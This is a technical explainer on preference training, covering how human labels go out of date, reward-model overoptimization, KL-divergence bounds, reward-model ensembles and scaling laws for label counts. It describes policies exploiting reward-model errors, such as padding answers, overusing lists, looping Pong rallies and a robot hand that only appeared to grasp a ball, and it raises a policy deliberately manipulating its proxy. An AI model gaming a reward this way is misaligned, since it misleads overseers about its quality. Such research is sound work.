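# How much fresh human feedback is needed as AI models are optimized further

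## How preference training works and why its labels go out of date

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust it towards answers that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to any given question, but recognising a good answer is far easier than writing one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers therefore pay people to choose between answers, and train the model on those choices. However, people judge answers from one version of the model, and training then changes it. The more it changes, the less relevant the old judgements are to its current answers, and at some point developers need new ones. How many they need, and how often, depends on how the training works.

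### One training cycle

Preference training starts with a language model that already answers questions passably because developers have trained it to imitate example answers. This model is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here, each action is a whole answer, and the policy is the language model.

The policy produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. That choice is a preference label. Labelling forms often offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before using it. The label only records which answer was better, so the preferred answer can still be wrong.

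Next, the developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is a second language model with an extra output layer, so that it returns a single number, the score, for any prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, a comparison that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) drew in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the training loss is −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer), which is 0.31 if the reward model puts the chosen answer ahead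 by 1, and 1.31 if it puts it behind by 1. Only differences enter the formula, so a score means nothing by itself, and researchers can set the zero wherever they like.

Then the developers freeze the reward model and optimize the policy against it. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. People take no part in this step, which reduces the amount of human labeling needed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarize texts using two million scored answers and at most 60,000 human labels.

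Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a prompt x and an answer y, training then maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the current policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets how strict the penalty is.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The logarithm in that penalty, averaged over the answers the current policy writes, is the KL divergence. It is zero if training has changed nothing. If every answer the policy now writes is ten times as likely as under the reference policy, the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Researchers use KL divergence to gauge optimization pressure.

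There is also a way to optimize without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The standard formula for how far this moves the policy is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

so that n = 10 gives 1.4 nats, n = 1,000 about 5.9, and n = 60,000 about 10. Past the first few draws, each doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats, which makes large KL values very expensive to reach by this route.

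The formula can be derived from ranks. Each answer that the reference policy might write has a rank u between 0 and 1, in order of score. The rank of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1, and the average logarithm of that density over the winning draws is log n − (n−1)/n.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. However large n gets, best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly right when the n draws seldom contain the same answer twice,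 which is a fair assumption for paragraphs but a poor one for yes-or-no questions.

KL divergence, measured in nats, is also comparable only within one method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL divergence without making any answer better or worse.

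### Why old labels mislead

The reward model is trained only on answers from the reference policy. Suppose that, among those answers, the longer one was always better. The reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores, which does no harm until the policy writes answers longer than any in the sample, where the extra length is padding. Gao and colleagues give this example, and policies in some of their other experiments did produce very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. On such answers the reward model is extrapolating, and optimization pushes the policy towards whatever answers the reward model overrates. Past some point the score keeps rising while the quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

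Collecting more labels on the reference policy's answers may not fix this, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains. The argument depends on the assumption that no reward model can reproduce human judgement exactly, which is true of every reward model so far. The fitted model is therefore accurate on answers the reference policy writes often, but makes errors on answers it writes rarely. As training changes the policy, those rare answers become common. Even an unlimited supply of the old labels would only produce the reward model that best fits the old answers, and a different one would generally fit the new answers better.

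The problem appeared before chatbots, in work by Christiano and colleagues that trained game-playing agents and simulated robots from comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. They normally gathered comparisons throughout training, but in one ablation (a test that removes a single component) they gathered them only at the start. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play, so they presumably showed many lost points and few won ones. Human error cannot explain the result, because the labels in this test came from the game's true score rather than from people.

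Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured how much accuracy reward models lose on unfamiliar data. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks as the annotator did, so guessing would score 50%. They trained three language models as reward models on each of three preference datasets, then tested each one on fresh pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five others. Accuracy was 3 to 14 percentage points lower on the other datasets. One reward model with seven billion parameters fell from 82.5% to 69.0%, losing about two fifths of its margin over guessing.

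These drops are only a rough guide to the effect of optimization. The other datasets differ in their prompts as well as their answers, and GPT-4 labeled some of them while people labeled others, so a change of answers alone would probably cause a smaller drop. However, optimization pushes a policy toward the reward model's mistakes, which doesn't happen with a fixed dataset.

Ziegler and colleagues ran a more direct test with human labellers. They trained two summarizing policies with 60,000 labels each. One policy's labels were all on answers from the original model, while the other's included new answers from the policy as it trained. Judges preferred the second policy's summaries on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a happier or a more descriptive style, 5,000 labels of either kind worked equally well. The summarization results are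 noisy (a Reddit summarizer with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time), but it is plausible that fresh labels matter less on simpler tasks, because a reward model that can recognize happier text after a few thousand examples has fewer errors left to correct.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct for stale labels without collecting new ones. They periodically refitted the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. With a larger reward model as judge, a one-billion-parameter summarizer's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. The reweighting doesn't account for all of that gain, because the method also measures the KL penalty from a recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method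 reached 71.7%.

Some evidence suggests that fresher data is not always better. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports DPO experiments in which training on a model's own answers did not always help, and made the small model Phi-2 perform worse. It concludes that the mismatch between old and new answers is not the only factor in preference training, and perhaps not the main one, and that the diversity and quality of the answers also matter. In DPO, though, the model learns directly from the answers in the pairs, so a weak model trained on its own weak answers has an extra handicap. The result is evidence against a general rule that fresher data is better, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike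 those it was fitted to.

### Offline, iterated and online collection

Developers can collect labels on one of three schedules. In offline collection, they gather every label before training, on answers from the reference policy. In iterated collection, they gather a batch, fit the reward model, optimize the policy with the reward model frozen, and then gather another batch on the new policy's answers. In online collection, they gather labels while the policy is training and refit the reward model at short intervals. Ziegler and colleagues tried offline and online collection on GPT-2, and refitted the reward model 19 times during an online run.

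A label is on-policy if the answer came from the current policy or a very recent version of it. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term loosely, for answers from the current family of models. Under iterated collection, each batch is on-policy when people label it and becomes less so as further optimization changes the model.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical analysis, gives an error bound whose reward-model part depends on how well the reward model fits its training data and how well that data covers the current policy's outputs. More relevant labels improve the fit, while labels on answers closer to the current policy's improve the coverage. The analysis does not give a rule for how many labels of either kind to collect.

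Researchers use the word "online" in two senses, which causes much confusion. Often it means only that the policy keeps writing new answers during training and a frozen reward model scores them. In Lin and colleagues' iterative version of DPO, for example, the current policy writes eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a new training pair. In the other sense, people label the new answers, and only this kind of online training brings in fresh feedback.

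The first kind can still be worth doing. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, Lin and colleagues' policy won 10.1% of comparisons after ordinary DPO, 13.6% after one round with the frozen reward model and 13.9% after two. GPT-4 supplied the labels for that reward model, so the experiment used no human preferences. Such rounds make more use of what a reward model has already learned, but they cannot correct its errors.

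Some developers do both. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 successive versions of a model for chatting in character on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Within each version, the team ran "online" reinforcement learning against finished reward models. Between versions, annotators judged new conversations and the team trained new reward models. Gao and colleagues use "online" differently, to mean periodically retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback, which is closer to iterated collection. To know how much human labelling a method needs, readers therefore have to check whether people or a model judged the new answers.

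### Letting a reward model play the human

Much of what researchers know about stale labels comes from experiments that used a model in place of human judges. Measuring how quality changes during optimization takes a great many judgements, because the differences are small, each estimate needs a large sample, and fitting a curve needs many estimates. Gao and colleagues judged this too expensive to do with people. Instead, they took a reward model with six billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human labels, and treated its scores as the true reward, called the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, fitted smaller reward models (from 3 million to 3 billion parameters) to most of those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models. Because the gold model can score any answer at almost no cost, they could measure at every step how far the small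 model's score, called the proxy, differed from the gold reward.

Among other things, the method leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. This problem cannot arise with a gold reward, because whatever it scores highly is good by definition.

Gao and colleagues' experiments, like those of Ackermann and colleagues, also leave out disagreement, because the gold model always picks the answer it scores higher. People are much less consistent. When Ziegler and his co-authors chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on story continuations and 46% on summaries.

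The gold model and the models trained to imitate it are the same kind of network. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so a small one may imitate a large one more easily than it would a person. A gold model's standards also stay fixed, whereas Nie and colleagues kept revising the questions they asked annotators as new failures and features appeared.

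All of these omissions probably make simulated labels look more useful than human ones, so a label count from a gold-reward experiment is best read as a low estimate of how many human labels are needed. Christiano and colleagues offer one of the few direct comparisons. On their simulated robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as perfect synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. The labellers compared clips of a second or two and took three to five seconds per choice. Human labels could be much less efficient than synthetic ones when people have to judge two long answers to a hard question.

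## How far a fixed set of labels can be optimized against

Developers who stop collecting labels can still optimize the policy against their existing reward model, and the policy's answers keep improving for a while. Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how long the improvement lasts, by tracking the gold reward as they optimized a language model against proxy reward models of different sizes.

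### The shape of the curve

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues described the gold reward R in terms of its square root, d. For best-of-n sampling their results fit

R = d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning they fit

R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends back down. R is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores and is zero for the reference policy.

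Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/2b, where the gold reward is a²/4b. The reinforcement-learning curve has slope a − b − b·log d, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d.

With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, best-of-n peaks at d = 3, which is 9 nats or about 22,000 draws per prompt, with a gain of 0.9 standard deviations. But 150 draws (4 nats) already give a gain of 0.8, so the last ninth of the improvement takes nearly 150 times as many draws. For reinforcement learning, invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 put the peak at 55 nats, with a gain of 1.5. If better labels reduced b to 0.15, the peak would move to about 400 nats and the gain would double. Because this peak depends exponentially on a/b, a small error in estimating b produces a large error in the predicted peak, which makes the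 formula a risky guide to when to stop.

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats) well. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy's score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

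One of their test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a proxy of 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge". With 100 draws, the winner was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy's score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the winner was an answer about potholes, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. So the gold model makes mistakes as well, and the formulas describe how well a proxy tracks that model, which is not quite the same as how well it tracks the truth. (Single prompts are also erratic. The smooth curves only appear in averages over many.)

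### What more labels change

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with training sets of different sizes. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them gained almost nothing. Above that threshold, more labels gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimization. Larger proxies improved faster above the threshold, but they did not need noticeably fewer labels to reach it. Gao and colleagues note that this last result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up. Their labels had no noise, so the threshold would presumably be higher with human labels.

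They found no clean law for the effect of dataset size. With the number of labels fixed at 90,000, a and b changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count (in reinforcement learning, a hardly changed). They changed less regularly when the number of labels varied. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later proposed a law that combines the number of labels with the KL divergence, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

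Training longer on the same labels did not substitute for collecting new ones. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The four passes did not improve the gold reward after optimization, whereas four times the data improved it substantially. However, Gao and colleagues chose dataset sizes on either side of the threshold, where new labels matter most. The test rules out too few training steps as the cause of the threshold, but gives little evidence on whether a second pass would help with 100,000 labels.

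Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and how many labels they were trained on. If so, a larger reward model could make up for some missing labels, and developers could use a routine test to estimate how far to optimize. They found only weak evidence for this, and later work gives reason for caution. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same human preference data, varying only the random seeds. The largest were all about 71% accurate on held-out summaries. Yet two reward models with separate pretraining would pick a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Their average robustness might still be similar, but the held-out score doesn't show which answers a particular reward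 model will overrate.

### KL penalties and larger policies

The usual defence against overoptimization, the KL penalty, worked like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy's score but left the gold reward unchanged. On this evidence, a penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward but can't raise that peak, so it gets no more out of the labels than stopping at the right moment would. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

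Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited a reward model's mistakes sooner, or that a fixed set of labels supported less optimization of it. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The pattern was similar with proxy reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

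That is encouraging for anyone hoping to reuse old labels, but two policy sizes are weak evidence of a trend. Gao and colleagues also note that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their laws might not hold for one that was.

### Wasted effort and wrong turns

Two kinds of error in the reward model account for the shape of these curves. One is noise. Suppose the proxy's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error. Picking answers with high scores then means picking partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

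score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When the error has a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of any rise in the score is a real gain in quality and the rest is error. Expected quality still rises with the score, however far optimization goes. This kind of noise makes the curve less steep, and Gao and colleagues see its effect in the coefficient *a*, which is lower than the slope of the proxy's own score.

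Something else must turn the curve down, and Gao and colleagues think it is mostly extrapolation, as when answers grow longer until the extra length is padding. They attribute most of b to extrapolation and take its steady fall in larger proxies as a sign that those proxies extrapolate better. This is an interpretation of the fitted constants, since they did not measure the errors from noise and extrapolation separately. It suggests that fresh labels are useful for correcting extrapolation, because when they extended their formula to repeated rounds of labelling, the new rounds reduced the losses from extrapolation but not those from noise.

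*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows why a small scoring error can do much more damage as optimization goes further. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Overrating an answer by 1 point therefore multiplies its probability relative to accurately scored answers by exp(1/β). With β = 1 that is a factor of 2.7, which may do little harm if the answer was rare under the reference policy. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, it is a factor of 148.

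Their theory also revises the earlier picture by showing that the square root of KL divergence gives the exact gain in score only in special cases, such as when scores follow a normal distribution. In general, the gain is β times the sum of the KL divergences between the reference and trained policies in both directions. In their experiments on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to the highest score possible at each KL divergence, while three common training methods, including DPO, fell well short. This inefficiency may partly explain why Gao and colleagues saw reinforcement learning produce so much more KL divergence than best-of-n.

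### The same curve without a reward model

DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same kind of data with different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, although the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

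When the constraint was loose, most runs did best after a quarter of the data. Training on the remaining labels, which were all on old answers, made those models worse. Repetition can't be the reason, because each model saw each pair only once.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't establish which equation describes it.

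Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately. Size probably mattered more because in DPO the policy also serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy brings the benefits of a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that different policies can fit the labels equally well. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in each pair change relative to each other. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contains one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. A policy that writes A and B half the time each has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that always writes C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a policy can shift toward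 many answers that nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted probability onto sequences outside the data.

The old labels were also a poor guide to when quality had peaked. For DPO and SLiC, the trained model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. A developer needs judgements of the model's current answers to notice that the peak has passed.

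### Getting more out of the same labels

The best-studied way to optimize further against a fixed set of labels is to train several reward models on it and trust their scores less where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, and in some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They then rewarded the policy with either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that only one reward model overrates gains little under either rule.

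Neither cautious rule for combining the five reward models' scores led to overoptimization in best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Simply averaging the scores still led to overoptimization with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced overoptimization, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The ensemble improved results beyond what more labels achieved alone, so a developer can use both.

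The results were less favourable with real human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an ensemble of five reward models works better if each is pretrained separately, which is expensive, than if they differ only in their later training on labels. On one summarization test, the separately pretrained ensemble beat the original policy 90% of the time, against 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. But the policy still learned to exploit errors that all the members shared. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the labelled data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length, but when the training was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

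Ensembles miss such errors because reward models trained on the same labels tend to disagree on borderline cases, but far from the labelled answers they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their agreement can then be mistaken for confidence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the damage from its members' independent errors shrinks with the square root of the number of members, while the damage from a shared bias remains. Evaluation has the same weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they measured quality with a general language model that had never seen the preference data than when they used a larger reward model trained on it.

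Running several reward models also takes extra memory and computing time, so researchers have looked for warning signs within a single one. Common training methods compare each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, then make answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The worst mistake is therefore to put an answer on the wrong side of the average. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how small a change to the reward model's final layer would move an answer to the other side, and give less weight to answers that a small change would move. Their method needs no new labels and no access to the old ones. In tests with a gold model, it had a higher win rate than all competing methods, including an ensemble, in most settings.

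All of these methods are pessimistic, meaning that they discount a high score when there is reason to doubt it. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a threshold, and designed a pessimistic way of choosing among the draws that avoids this decline. They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so the test did not rely on a gold model. As n increased, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of the pessimistic method levelled off.

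But levelling off is not the same as continuing to improve, and Huang and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every method of choosing answers with an imperfect reward model. In the worst case, the chosen answers fall short of those from the policy the developer is aiming for by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's answers. C measures how far the target policy is from the reference policy. It is the average, over the target policy's answers, of how many times more likely each answer is under the target policy than under the reference policy. If C is 100 and ε is 0.05, on a scale where the best answer is worth 1, the shortfall is at least 0.125. If C were 400, ε would have to be half as large to keep the shortfall from growing. Using more computation to draw and choose answers does not reduce ε. That takes a better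 reward model, which usually requires more labels.

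## How many labels each further step of optimization requires

In the law that Aouad and colleagues propose, the achievable gain in gold reward from M comparisons and a budget of K nats of KL divergence grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit on improvement. While K is smaller, the policy can keep improving by moving further from the reference policy. Once log M is smaller, moving further gains nothing, and only more labels raise the limit. For log M to grow as fast as K, the number of labels has to grow exponentially with K.

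### Two ceilings on the gain

The law comes from a simplified model of choosing between answers. The gold rewards of a large stock of possible answers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Before seeing the prompt, and knowing nothing about the rewards, the developer picks M pairs of answers and learns which answer in each pair is better. Then the prompt arrives, and the trained policy chooses one of the relevant answers. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so it earns μ on average. The gain is the trained policy's average reward minus μ.

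The first ceiling depends only on the KL budget. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far the average of any quantity f can rise when a policy moves K nats from the reference policy:

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the reference policy)

Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. For normally distributed rewards the last term is then t²s²/2, and dividing both sides by t gives

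gain ≤ K/t + t·s²/2

This holds for every t, so the best ceiling comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = √(2K)/s, where both terms equal s√(K/2), and so

gain ≤ s√(2K)

Labels don't appear in this formula. Even a policy that knew every gold reward exactly could not gain more within the same budget.

The second ceiling depends only on the labels. M comparisons touch at most 2M different answers. The labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so the policy can expect only μ from it. The gain therefore can't exceed Z, the amount by which the best relevant answer among those 2M beats μ (or zero, if none does). On average, at most 2pM of the labelled answers are relevant. Since e^(tZ) is never more than 1 plus the sum of e^(t(reward − μ)) over those answers, its average is at most

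1 + 2pM·e^(t²s²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²s²/2)

The average of tZ is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t therefore gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + t·s²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the best choice of t gives

gain ≤ s√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

M labels can help at most as much as picking the best of about 2pM relevant answers. The logarithm appears because the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean when N is large.

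### The price of one more nat

Suppose one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, so p = 0.01. With 10,000 labels, about 200 labelled answers are relevant, and the ceiling is 3.3 standard deviations. With 1,000,000 labels, about 20,000 are relevant, and the ceiling is 4.5. A hundred times as many labels therefore raise the ceiling by just over a third. Doubling it from 3.3 would take about 80 billion labels.

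The two ceilings meet where K = log(1 + 2pM), which is 5.3 nats for 10,000 labels and 9.9 nats for 1,000,000. Each further nat therefore requires about e (2.7) times as many labels.

That is a minimum price, because the second ceiling assumes that the labels identify the best of the labelled answers. If each answer appears in only one pair, they can't. Aouad and colleagues also describe a way of choosing pairs that does identify it: take √(2M) answers and compare each one with every other. This uses no more than M comparisons and ranks all the answers, of which about p√(2M) are relevant to a given prompt. When M and K are both large, picking the best of these gives a gain of about

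s√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M))))

M is now under a square root inside the logarithm, so each additional nat requires e², or about 7.4, times as many labels. Over five nats, the number of labels grows by a factor of about 22,000, compared with about 150 at the earlier rate of e per nat. The table gives the number of labels for three KL budgets, again with p = 0.01.

| KL budget | Fewest labels that could support it | Labels needed when comparing every pair |
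|---|---|---|
| 3 nats | 950 | 2 million |
| 5 nats | 7,400 | 110 million |
| 7 nats | 55,000 | 6 billion |

The two bounds give little guidance on how many labels to buy, because a modest difference in gain corresponds to an enormous difference in labels. For very large datasets, the bounds on gain differ by a factor of at most √2, and Aouad and colleagues reasonably call them tight. At realistic sizes they are further apart. The guarantee for comparing every pair applies only when p√(2M) is at least 4, which takes 80,000 labels in this example. With 1,000,000 labels, the method ranks 1,414 answers, about 14 of them relevant. The best of 14 normal draws averages 1.7 standard deviations, compared with a ceiling of 4.5.

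The value of p is also a guess. Aouad and colleagues treat it as a simplified measure of how well labels collected for some prompts carry over to others. Halving p doubles the figures in the table's middle column and quadruples those in the right column. The model is therefore more useful for estimating how many times more labels a further step needs than for estimating the total number.

### Tests with a simulated judge

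Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, had a small Qwen3 model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward for any n.

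They fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to these peaks, with four candidates for f. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, log M for 99.0%, √M for 80.3% and M itself for 57.1%. √(log M) also fitted best for the two larger proxies, accounting for 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation. The results were nearly the same when, instead of using best-of-n, they reweighted the 8,192 answers to imitate a perfectly optimized policy under a KL penalty.

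They also tried noisy labels, drawing each one at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, and 33.6% of them differed from the gold model's preference. The law still accounted for 95% to 96% of the variation. This experiment is more informative than the accompanying proof, which includes an upper bound on how much reward the policy loses because noise scrambles the ranking. If the noise is on the same scale as s, this bound stays above one standard deviation until the dataset reaches roughly 10^70 comparisons. The actual loss is presumably far smaller, but only experiments can show that.

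The tests are strong evidence that gains grow much more slowly than M or √M, but only weak evidence for √(log M) over log M. With noise-free labels, a statistical test separated the two curves for the larger proxies but not for the smallest, and with noisy labels log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, differing after rescaling by at most about 4% of their total rise. The choice between them matters little for planning. Under both, a further gain of any fixed size requires multiplying the number of labels, and going from 300,000 labels to 300 million would add 85% of the rise already seen under √(log M) and 111% under log M.

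The experiment has several limits as a guide for developers. It used no labels from people. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best n for each proxy, but a developer without a gold model would have to guess when to stop, and would usually gain less. Because a and b were fitted freely, the fits test the shape of the curve but not the constants in the theory. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so they don't directly test the advice that K should grow in step with log M.

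Some of the improvement credited to extra labels may come from the greater variety of prompts, because each prompt always contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of questions and the number of solutions per question separately, using a pool of 11,000 mathematics questions and labels for whether each solution was correct. At the same total size, reward models trained on more questions were consistently better at picking out correct solutions, especially from 64 candidates. If the same is true of preferences, spreading the same 300,000 labels over more prompts would have raised the gold reward further.

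The assumption of normally distributed rewards looks less troubling. When Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four test prompts, all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, so the scaling results come from a setting that already departs from that assumption. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also shows that the ceiling based on K holds for sub-Gaussian rewards, whose extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution would produce.

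### Why real reward models might need fewer labels

The model's most consequential assumption is that the rewards of different answers are unrelated. A label on one answer then gives no information about answers outside the dataset, so finding better answers requires labelling more of them. Real reward models, however, are useful because they generalize. In Aouad and colleagues' own experiment, none of the 128 test prompts had labelled answers. If the quality of an answer depended on a few recognizable features, a modest number of labels might be enough to estimate how much each feature matters, and the exponential requirement would disappear. The proof therefore does not establish a limit for real reward models, and the main evidence for the law is the measured curves.

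Shared features don't always help enough, though. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed policies that differ from the reference policy only in the weights they give to a fixed set of features. They proved that any offline method using M labels on the reference policy's answers has a worst-case error at least proportional to C/M, once M is large enough. The error is the KL divergence between the best policy and the learned one. C, the coverage, measures how much more the features vary among the best policy's answers than among the reference policy's, and can grow as e^R, where R is the largest total weight the features can have.

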